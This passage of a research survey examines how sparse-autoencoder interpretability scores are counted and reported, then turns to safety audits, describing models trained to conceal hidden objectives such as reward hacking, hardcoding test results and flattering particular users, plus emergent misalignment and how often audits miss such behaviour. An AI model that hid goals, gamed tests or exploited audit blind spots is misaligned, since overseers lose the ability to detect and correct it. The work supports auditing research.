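| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

Three of the groups have only five latents, so the exact gaps mean little, but Delphi's scores rank the groups in the same order as the best scores do. Leaving out the five most concentrated latents would lower Delphi's average from 83.8% to 82.5%, and leaving out the next twelve as well would lower it to 76.9%. So the effect of filtering out token-identity latents depends heavily on where researchers set the cutoff.

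The tests may favour short explanations about words. For one latent, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. A human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the scorer makes more mistakes when an explanation includes qualifications, even ones that make it more accurate. Some of the human explanations may also have been worse at predicting when a latent fires.

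### How the definition changes the count

Cho and colleagues analysed 3.9 million latents across six language models. Their main method starts from the 20 tokens that activate a latent most strongly and calculates two numbers. The gap ratio is

gap = (*v*₁ − *v*₂) / *v*₁

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two highest activations. The purity is

purity = maxₜ *n*ₜ / 20

where *n*ₜ is the number of the 20 entries that are forms of the word *t*. If a latent's two highest activations are 10 and 6, its gap ratio is 0.4. If 14 of its 20 entries are forms of "follow", its purity is 0.7. A further condition requires the top token to begin a word, which excludes fragments such as "ing".

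The table gives the counts for GPT-2 Small under four settings. Cho and colleagues use the third for their main results.

| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Must begin a word | Latents found | Relative to one layer's 24,576 latents | Relative to all 294,912 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
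| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The paper reports the percentages in the fifth column, which divide a count from all twelve layers by the number of latents in one layer. A reader could easily mistake 29.2% for the share of latents that respond to a single token. The last column gives the true shares. Even under the loosest of these settings, removing every single-token latent could change the pass rate for all twelve layers by at most 2.4 percentage points.

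The condition about word beginnings matters most, cutting the count from 4,227 to 364 on its own. But the share of explanations that name the top token rises only from 61% to 64%, so the excluded latents seem to be about as easy to explain as those that remain. Someone checking whether easy latents inflate a score therefore has little reason to leave word fragments out of the count.

The other two conditions also have quirks. In practice, Cho and colleagues group words that share a stem, so one "single-token" latent fires on "follow", "follows", "followed" and "following". The gap ratio can also reject latents that clearly recognise a single token. If the 20 entries are separate occurrences, a latent that fires at a strength of 10 every time "triangle" appears has a gap ratio of zero and fails.

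The number of entries makes a difference too. In a newer export of the data, the count fell from 219 with the top five entries to 164 with the top ten. (The main count of 364 uses 20 entries from an older export, so it isn't directly comparable.)

Most of the filters in earlier sections would keep single-token latents. The eight examples that Cho and colleagues list fire on 0.009% to 0.024% of tokens, or roughly 900 to 2,400 times in 10 million tokens. These rates are well above a typical minimum and far below the usual threshold for a dense latent. In SAEs for GPT-2, the share of single-token latents almost doubled as the dictionary grew eightfold.

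### Layers and SAE families

In GPT-2 Small, 331 of the 364 single-token latents are in layer 0, 17 are in layer 1, and no other layer has more than four. This makes sense because the model has done little to combine a word with its context by layer 0. Filtering out these latents would therefore affect a study of layer 0 far more than one of the middle layers, but even in layer 0 they make up only 1.35% of the dictionary under the main definition.

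Only 82 of Gemma 2 2B's 2,626 single-token latents are in layer 0, but this apparent difference from GPT-2 may come from how Cho and colleagues identified them. They compared each latent's decoder direction with the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. They kept latents that matched one token much better than any other, with a gap ratio in the top 1% for their layer. This method can select at most about 164 of a layer's 16,384 latents, so the counts could not have shown a concentration like GPT-2's.

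The method's 1% ceiling also affects a comparison of SAE designs. Six of the eight SAEs with 16,384 latents that the researchers tested on one layer of Gemma 2 2B had between 0.92% and 0.99% single-token latents. The researchers conclude that the choice of activation function makes little difference there, but those figures are all just below the ceiling, which could be hiding real differences.

The method also affects comparisons between SAE families, the collections that different groups have trained. Judged by activations, single-token latents were 46 times as common in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B as in the LlamaScope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The LlamaScope researchers trained their SAEs with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU, which changed the pattern of activations. Judged by decoder directions, single-token latents were only about twice as common in the Gemma SAEs, at 0.55%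 (3,759 of 688,128) compared with 0.27% (2,872 of 1,048,576) in the Llama SAEs.

Cho and colleagues treat the 46-fold figure cautiously because the language models, training data and dictionary sizes also differ. An activation-based filter would remove almost nothing from LlamaScope, even though LlamaScope contains thousands of latents tied to particular tokens.

### Networks that have learned nothing

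A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so an SAE trained on it shouldn't contain abstract concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores would distinguish such an SAE from one trained on a trained network. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained networks with three random versions. One had new random weights throughout, one kept the trained embeddings but randomised everything else, and one was the original network before training.

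In all of these versions, a given token always entered the network as the same vector. The researchers also ran a control in which a trained network received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so two occurrences of "triangle" had different vectors. They trained SAEs on every version, sampled 100 latents at random from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B explain and score them.

For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the random networks overlapped with those of the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random networks scored worse relative to the trained ones, so the scores did sometimes reflect training.

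A likely reason is that a random network still keeps tokens apart. Suppose an activation vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of what is present in the text and the columns of *D* are the corresponding directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the sparse list is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may even strengthen it, but they leave open which effect matters more.

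To see what kind of latents the SAEs had learned, they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of its activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

which is zero when a latent fires on only one token. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if latents become more abstract. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not show the same growth with depth.

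In the random networks, latents with lower entropy tended to score higher. The relationship was weaker in the trained networks, where some latents fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations.

An average score can hide the difference between latents that recognise a single token and latents that recognise a broader pattern. In layer 16, a latent from a random network fires on the word "record", with an entropy of 0.001 and a score of 0.969. A latent from the trained network fires on numbers in addresses and formal documents, with an entropy of 0.414 and a score of 0.957. Their scores are almost the same, but only the second latent suggests that the network has learned to group different tokens by their role.

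An explanation can score highly even if it identifies the wrong token. For one latent from a random network, the example passages contain "undaunted", "vaunted", "headhunted" and "haunted", but the explanation describes the token "ol" and still scored 0.926. The explainer may have been given other passages, but its explanation clearly doesn't fit these.

These results show that single-token latents can produce high average scores without any learned concepts, but not that they produce most of the score in a trained network, where entropy is higher. A direct test would remove the low-entropy latents and compare the trained and random networks again. If the trained networks then scored clearly higher, single-token latents would have masked the difference.

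In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. SAEs with directions or activation patterns constrained to random values scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. So a high score is weak evidence that either the network or the SAE has learned much.

### Latents chosen to represent reasoning

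Researchers often look for latents that represent a particular concept, and token-dependent latents can be far more common in such a selection than in the whole dictionary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked latents by how much more strongly they activated on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, then took the top 100 for each of 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset.

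Between 30% and 78% of these latents were highly token-dependent, meaning 30 tokens accounted for more than half of their activation. This is a much looser definition than Cho and colleagues used, since a latent that responds equally to 30 words would qualify. The percentages also can't be applied to the whole dictionary, because the latents weren't a random sample. They were ranked by the difference between two kinds of text, which favours words that are common in one and rare in the other, such as "wait" in written-out reasoning.

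Ma and colleagues then took a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. The increase was at least 0.8 standard deviations for 23% to 66% of the latents.

They also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose activations on reasoning text have a fixed part of size *a*, caused by a recurring word, and a variable part of overall size *b*, spread evenly over *m* other directions. In the simplest case, where each direction has its own latent, a sparsity penalty with weight λ removes activations smaller than λ/2 and reduces the size of the rest by λ/2.

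Each of the *m* directions has a typical size of *b*/√*m*. With *a* = *b* = 1, *m* = 100 and λ = 0.4, the fixed cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, while most of the other activations, whose typical size is 0.1, disappear. The SAE keeps 64% of the cue's squared size but only about 1.2% of the others'. This idealised calculation doesn't model how an SAE trains, but it shows how a latent for "wait" could survive while more varied signs of reasoning are lost.

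Ma and colleagues examined 248 latents that had not responded to the inserted tokens, and none met their definition of a genuine reasoning latent. For each one, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. The definition is strict, and a model could still represent reasoning across many latents at once. But the result suggests that filtering by token identity can't by itself separate concepts from superficial patterns.

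### Should researchers remove them?

The case for removing token-identity latents is that they reveal little. The word "triangle" is already in the input, so a latent labelled "triangle" shows mainly that the network still encodes that word. If people take a high percentage of interpretable latents to mean that researchers understand the model's concepts, including thousands of word detectors in it will mislead them. This is presumably part of the appeal of EleutherAI's suggestion to screen out latents that a simple rule describes.

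One reply is that the model uses these latents. Cho and colleagues tested this by ablation. They deleted a latent's contribution, ran the rest of the network, and measured the change in the logit of the latent's token (the score the model gives that token as a possible next word). For comparison, they deleted other latents of similar strength from the same SAE.

The test covered 208 conditions, each one layer from one of seven pairings of a model with an SAE family. In 178 of them, deleting single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting the comparison latents did. The results were strongest for Gemma 2 9B, where all 42 layers showed the effect, and weakest for the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, where only nine of 26 did.

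Deleting a latent usually had a small effect. In six of the seven pairings, the median drop in the token's logit was between 0.002 and 0.027, which reduces the token's odds by less than 3%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median drop was 0.37, or about 31% lower odds. Even there, other latents seem to compensate, because after 98% of the deletions the token's rank among the possible next words at that layer changed little.

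Some effect was also to be expected, because Cho and colleagues had chosen latents whose directions resembled a token's embedding. To check this, they compared these latents with the most similar latents that were not single-token. The single-token latents still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine tests, though similarity alone accounted for some of the drop. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average drop was 1.9 for single-token latents and 1.3 for the comparison group.

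The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that single-token latents are noise. But the case for removing them doesn't depend on their being noise, since a latent can affect the output and still have an uninformative label.

A stronger objection to removal is that the filters can't distinguish a simple word detector from a latent that recognises a word in a particular context. A latent that fires on every "stop" and one that fires on "stop" only after "don't" can have the same purity. The Boltz-1 latent for the HRD motif would likewise look like a plain histidine detector if judged only by the amino acid it fires on.

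It is therefore better to score token-identity latents and report the results with and without them. For Delphi's explanations in the study by Parkhamchuk and Payne, that would mean reporting 83.8% for all 27 latents and 82.5% without the five most concentrated. Readers could then see how much the average depends on easy cases, and nobody would have to decide whether to include those latents.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, take another approach that keeps every latent in the total. They drew 1,000 latents at random from an ordinary SAE for Qwen3.5-9B. A latent passed if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it, all from different documents, shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% passed, with a sampling margin of about 2.3 percentage points. In an SAE that they trained on averages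 over longer stretches of text, 34.8% passed.

A latent for "triangle" would fail this test but still count among the 1,000, so it could not raise the result. But the other 82.8% mixes clear word detectors with latents that have no clear meaning. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether a low figure reflects simple latents or unintelligible ones.

Both approaches require researchers to state their definition and give results by layer, because a figure for the whole network can hide a large effect in layer 0. Researchers comparing SAE families should also check that the definition works equally well for each family. For example, the activation-based rule would leave LlamaScope's score almost unchanged, and a reader could wrongly conclude that its latents rarely depend on a single word.

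## How do well-known claims look when every unit is counted?

Even when researchers state exactly what they counted to get a percentage, other people may leave out the conditions when they repeat it. Five well-known claims about interpretability show how this happens.

Three of the claims date from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs on a tiny language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained much larger SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. The other two claims come from late 2026, when Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap argued that individual neurons are clearer than most researchers had thought.

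The last column of the table gives the strongest claim each set of results supports about all units, whether neurons or latents.

| Source | What people remember | Units examined | What the count leaves out | Scoring rule | Strongest statement about all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 can explain neurons | All 307,200 neurons | No neurons | Score of at least 0.8 for predicting activations | About 0.3% have a passing explanation |
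| Bricken and colleagues | 512 neurons became over 4,000 features | Mainly one dictionary of 4,096 latents | Wider dictionaries, up to 131,072 latents | Human ratings from 0 to 14 | The typical latent is interpretable in that dictionary, but not in very wide ones |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude contains millions of identified concepts | Three dictionaries, with a few latents studied closely | Dead latents: 2%, 35% and 65% | Claude's ratings of how well text fits a description | At most 35% of the largest dictionary could have an explanation based on the test text |
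| Cammarata | 90% of neurons have one job | Neuron poles in one model | Some weak activations | Judgement of whether a pole has one main job | At least 80% of neurons have one main job per pole, if the audited poles are representative |
| Shone and Dunlap | Neurons rarely mix concepts | Sampled cases of what neurons add to the output | Differences in what makes a neuron fire | Whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | It happens in about 1% of cases or fewer, which gives no share of neurons |

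### OpenAI's neuron explanations

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons, so its result needs no correction for coverage. It scored the explanations by simulation, and over 1,000 of them, covering about 0.33% of the neurons, scored at least 0.8. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average score as 0.15 and notes that scores fell in deeper layers. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

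The number of successes depends on which passages are used in the test. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) compares two versions of OpenAI's scoring. One uses only random passages, which represent ordinary text but may include none on which the neuron fires strongly. The other adds the neuron's strongest passages, which penalizes predictions that are too low more than those that are too high, so explanations that are too broad tend to pass. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, reports that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. That would be roughly 5,200 neurons, about five times the number that reached a score of 0.8.

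An explanation could score high and still be poor at predicting when a neuron fires. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) retested 300 of the top-scoring explanations. Each had originally been scored on ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. The new test measured whether the neuron fired on all the inputs that fit its explanation and on no others. The average F1 score was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. If precision and recall were equal, that score would mean that the neuron didn't fire on 44% of the inputs that fit the explanation, and that 44% of the inputs it did fire on didn't fit.

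The 0.33% figure is the share of neurons that one pipeline could explain in 2023, not the share that are interpretable. An explanation can fail because GPT-4 described a clear neuron badly, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. OpenAI also raised the scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gave both the 1,000 successes and the 307,200 attempts, so readers could work out the percentage. But OpenAI had written that the successful explanations accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", and The Decoder wrote that they accounted for most of the neuron's activation behaviour. This leaves out the restriction to top activations, and a neuron's weaker activations could be about something else entirely.

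### "Towards Monosemanticity"

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of many sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a short web summary of their paper, describes this as decomposing 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

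That number is the size of the dictionary, which the researchers set in advance at eight times the number of neurons, so it would have been 4,096 however well training had gone. If just 96 of those latents (2.3%) never fired or had no clear meaning, the number of usable latents would no longer exceed 4,000. Bricken and colleagues reset latents that stopped firing during training, which reduced the number of dead ones but did not guarantee that every latent would be useful.

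The paper itself makes the more informative claim that the typical feature is interpretable. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the paper's rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A claim about the typical latent needs only a majority to pass, so it can hold even if a fair number of latents are excluded from scoring. For example, if 80% of the scored latents passed, most of the whole dictionary would have passing explanations as long as coverage was above 62.5%.

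But the claim does not extend to all the dictionaries in the study. In a later research note, Templeton, Batson and Henighan of Anthropic recalled that most latents in very wide SAEs fell into an "ultralow density cluster", where latents fired very rarely and were not obviously interpretable. The typical latent was interpretable in a dictionary of 4,096 but not obviously so in a much wider one trained on the same language model. Bricken and colleagues had reported the cluster in the original paper. They also published example passages for the latents in 90 dictionaries, so readers could examine more than the one the team had analysed most closely.

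Bronsdon's company blog post, *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity*, leaves out most of this and summarises the result as making AI "70% interpretable". According to the post, human raters matched 70% of the nearly 15,000 latents in a GPT-2 Small dictionary to single concepts. The detailed analysis in *Towards Monosemanticity* was of a different and much smaller model. Even if 70% of the latents were interpretable, that would not make 70% of "AI", or even of one model, interpretable, because an SAE reconstructs only part of the activity at one point in the network.

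### "Scaling Monosemanticity"

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. They reported that roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, respectively, which leaves about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million live latents. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents.

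So even if every live latent in the largest dictionary had a good explanation, the explained share on that sample could not exceed 35%. A standard pipeline would probably explain far less. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so the dictionary's latents fired fewer than 3 billion times in 10 million tokens. That is about 255 firings per live latent, compared with about 2,900 in the smallest dictionary. Since a few very frequent latents raise the average, a rule requiring 200 firings would probably exclude most of the live latents in the largest dictionary and far fewer in the smallest.

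The paper's best-known evidence concerns a handful of latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. For each of four such latents, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the description fitted the text at about 1,000 activations. The text consistently fitted the description at strong activations, but less well at weak ones. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers said they chose these four because they were easy to interpret, and did not mean them to be representative. They wanted to show that interpretable latents exist, and left broader claims to a separate analysis of randomly sampled ones.

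The ratings also leave out sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues said they found harder to measure. A latent could get perfect ratings and still fail to activate on half of all mentions of the bridge.

*I am the Golden Gate Bridge* stated that Anthropic had identified how "millions of concepts" are represented inside Claude Sonnet. There were millions of live latents, but equating them with millions of concepts assumes that nearly all of them have a clear meaning and that different latents stand for different concepts. Four examples chosen for their clarity cannot establish either assumption. Anthropic's online catalogue of 1,000 randomly selected latents from each dictionary, which a reader recommends in the comments on the post, is a better guide to what an ordinary latent looks like.

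### The claim that 90% of neurons have one job

Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90% of the neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

Every neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. If 10% of poles lack one main job, this could affect as few as 10% of neurons, if the failures occur in pairs, or as many as 20%, if each is in a different neuron. The other 80% to 90% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, but those two jobs could be unrelated.

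The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The essay treats this as a single job that has branched, but a rater who saw only the finished neuron might count two. Another neuron, which responds to the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated jobs because the labelling tool used only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next.

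Cammarata notes that the 90% figure also depends on weak activations, which make a neuron look broader. The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In the sets examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, but Cammarata describes these samples as relatively small. He regards the 90% as a rough indication and included a number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

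The essay cites OpenAI's 1.7% as an example of how poor the early results were, but the 1.7% and the 90% come from different tests. OpenAI tested whether a short description could predict a neuron's activations, while Cammarata judged whether the things a pole responds to belong together. A pole could easily pass Cammarata's test without having a description that would pass OpenAI's, so the two figures don't show a fiftyfold improvement.

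Tigges and colleagues tested neuron descriptions on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and it was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. This is encouraging, although random text is an easy comparison. The researchers focus on strong activations because removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the Qwen model's experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

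However, inneratom-ai found that this calculation leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts chosen for that token. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they also kept every neuron in the shared expert. Counting both, they kept about 18% of the neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% increase. Most activations still matter little on a given token, but the share that matters is about 1.5 to 2.3 times the original figure.

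The choice of tokens can also make neurons look more selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens sent to their expert. Grouping the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the text. The same may not hold for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will test the 90% estimate directly.

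Headlines dropped much of the detail within days of the essay's publication. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) said in its headline that the functions of 90% of neurons can be explained, replacing poles with neurons and "one main job" with "explained". Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* said in its headline that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. The essay's figure of 99% to 100% is for the last layer of an image model that Cammarata had retrained with an improved design.

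A more careful summary also changed the meaning. In *David Africa's Shortform*, Africa (2026) described 2% to 4% of neurons as looking like arbitrary mixtures, but Cammarata had described that share of poles as not yet understood. Such a pole may be an arbitrary mixture, or it may have a clear function that nobody has found. Africa did warn that the summary might contain misunderstandings and noted that the essay's most optimistic conclusions were speculative.

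### The claim that neurons rarely mix concepts

Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it adds to the model's output. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds its one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's internal state. Their leading example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at its inputs would probably call this neuron polysemantic. But it has the same effect on the output in both cases, which an existing automated description missed because it covered only when the neuron fires.

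This is a reasonable way to define a neuron's function, but most automated pipelines test whether a short description of the inputs predicts when the neuron fires. A low rate of mixed outputs doesn't mean that such a description would work.

A neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is also a share of cases rather than of neurons, and one neuron can supply many cases. Suppose researchers sampled 100 cases from each of 100 neurons and found two unrelated concepts in 100 of the 10,000. All 100 could come from one neuron, or each neuron could have produced one, so the share of neurons that sometimes mix concepts could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

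The words "at once" also matter, because a neuron's vector reverses when its activation is negative. The neuron could therefore promote one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others without ever adding both together. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, restate the finding as neurons "rarely" adding two unrelated concepts at once, which drops the reference to sampled cases but is otherwise faithful. Shortening it further to "neurons rarely have two meanings" would make it a claim about inputs as well, and the "John" neuron would be a counterexample.

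## What can a safety audit conclude from the explained latents?

In a safety audit, auditors check a model for dangerous or hidden behaviour, often before its release. Auditors who use an SAE can make a presence claim, that a latent for some concept, such as deceiving the user, exists and affects what the model does. They can also make an absence claim, that they looked for such a latent and found none, usually to imply that the model lacks the concept or the behaviour.

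A filtered dictionary can fully support a claim that a particular feature is present in the model. Suppose auditors find a latent that seems to fire on plans to deceive. They can test the explanation on new passages, then strengthen or delete the latent and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If both tests succeed, the claim holds even if nobody has explained the other million latents. The tests don't show that this latent is the main cause of the behaviour, because an excluded latent may contribute more.

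A claim that a model does not represent a concept depends on the latents that nobody explained. If auditors search the labels for "deception" and find nothing, the dictionary may contain no such latent, but a filter may also have removed the latent, or its label may be poor. Even if the dictionary contains no such latent, the model may represent deception in a way the SAE did not learn.

### How often a label search misses

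Suppose a hypothetical dictionary has 100,000 latents, 70,000 of them labeled. The labels cover 58,000 of the 60,000 common latents but only 12,000 of the 40,000 rare ones. Overall coverage is 70%, but coverage of rare latents is 30%.

If an auditor searches for a concept that has a single rare latent, such as a particular nerve agent, the search has a 70% chance of missing it. This assumes that the latent is as likely to have a label as any other rare latent, and that every label is accurate. If only 80% of the labels are good enough for the search to match, the chance of missing it rises to 76%.

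The miss rate determines how much a failed search should change the auditor's mind. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the dictionary contains the latent, and let *m* be the miss rate. If the search never produces a false match, the probability that the latent exists after the search finds nothing is

*P*(exists | nothing found) = π*m* / (π*m* + 1 − π)

An auditor who starts at a probability of 50% should end at 41% when the miss rate is 70%, so the search provides very little evidence. Someone who relied on the overall coverage of 70%, and therefore assumed a miss rate of 30%, would end at 23%. Lowering the probability to 5% would require a miss rate of about 5%.

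A concept may have several latents, which gives the search more chances. If the filter removed each one independently, the chance of missing all *k* of them would be 0.7*ᵏ*. But latents for the same concept tend to be rare for the same reason. If a corpus hardly mentions chemical weapons, a minimum firing count could remove the latents for a nerve agent, its ingredients and its symptoms all at once. A simple way to model this is to suppose that the latents share one fate with probability *s* and are otherwise independent:

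*m*ₖ = 0.7*s* + (1 − *s*) 0.7*ᵏ*

| Rare latents for the concept | Miss rate if independent | Miss rate if they share a fate half the time | Miss rate if they always share a fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 52% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| 10 | 3% | 36% | 70% |

Random sampling works well for estimating a pass rate but is little help in ruling out rare latents. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen latents concerns deception, the upper limit on the share of the dictionary that does is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. A dictionary of a million latents could therefore still contain about 3,000 that concern deception.

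### What auditing games show about missed behaviours

Auditing games let researchers measure miss rates, because the organisers know what they hid. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Three of four human teams found the objective. The teams' methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and analysis of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

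*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) allows that comparison in a larger test. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess to it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

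Sheshadri and colleagues' SAE tool ran 50 generic prompts through the model and collected the 50 strongest latents at each token. A language model then judged whether the latents at a token shared a theme, and the tool discarded tokens where they did not. The agent therefore found latents by how strongly they fired and relied on their labels to understand them. The researchers give these cutoffs, but not the share of tokens that this coherence filter discarded. The filter reduces noise, but it could also hide a rare, relevant latent that fires among unrelated ones.

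Overall, the SAE tool provided little benefit on any type of model, but it did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in eight of 16 runs with the SAE, compared with one of 16 without extra tools. Latents about AI governance and criticism of government had led the agent to ask about AI policy. Two methods that used only the model's text output succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

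Another model was trained to cheat on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed latents about competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and never tested for the cheating. Explaining more latents would not have helped, because the relevant ones already had labels and the agent saw them.

The choice of prompts may also have mattered. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and no tool that inspected its internals helped audit it. A latent for that situation may never fire on generic prompts, so it would be missing from any ranking of the latents that did.

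These results also show that failing to find a hidden behaviour can be weak evidence that a model has none. Every model tested had one, but with ordinary chat tools the agent named it in only 35.5% of runs. On the hardest group of models, the average across tools was 22.2%. A more capable investigator might do much better, but auditors need an estimate of how often their method misses hidden behaviours before they claim that a model has none.

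### Ranking every latent and explaining the top ones

The best reply to these worries about coverage is that auditors can rank every latent by its relevance to the behaviour they are investigating, without labelling them first, and then explain only those at the top. A latent that an automated pipeline excluded because it fires rarely or has a confusing description is still in the dictionary, so it can rank first.

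Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this at OpenAI. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious on unrelated questions. The researchers wanted to know what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents and computed, for each one,

Δᵢ = (average activation after training) − (average activation before training)

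over 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour. They averaged the increase over nine misaligned models and kept about 1,000 latents that increased the most. Then they steered GPT-4o with each candidate, adding its decoder direction to the model's activations, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. Only then did they work out what the ten latents represented, by reading the passages that activated them most and using a language model to help.

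The best known of the ten is a "toxic persona" latent, which fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. This is strong evidence for a presence claim, and it does not depend on labels for the other latents. Wang and colleagues also report the dictionary's size and the number of candidates, so readers can calculate that the steering test covered less than 0.05% of the latents.

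The latent was also useful for early warning. When 5% of the training examples contained bad code or bad health advice, its activation rose substantially, although the misalignment score was still zero. Its activation also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

However, low activation of the toxic persona latent would not have shown that a model was safe. Some models trained on human-written data gave a small share of malicious answers even though the latent was not very active in them. An auditor who checked only this latent would have missed those answers. Wang and colleagues think the answers had a different cause, since they were closely linked to general incoherence.

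### The selection that remains

Ranking removes the need for prior labels but still involves several choices, starting with which prompts to use. A latent that doesn't fire on those prompts, before or after training, has a Δ of zero however important it is on others. The ranking can therefore miss behaviour that needs a trigger, such as a particular date or user.

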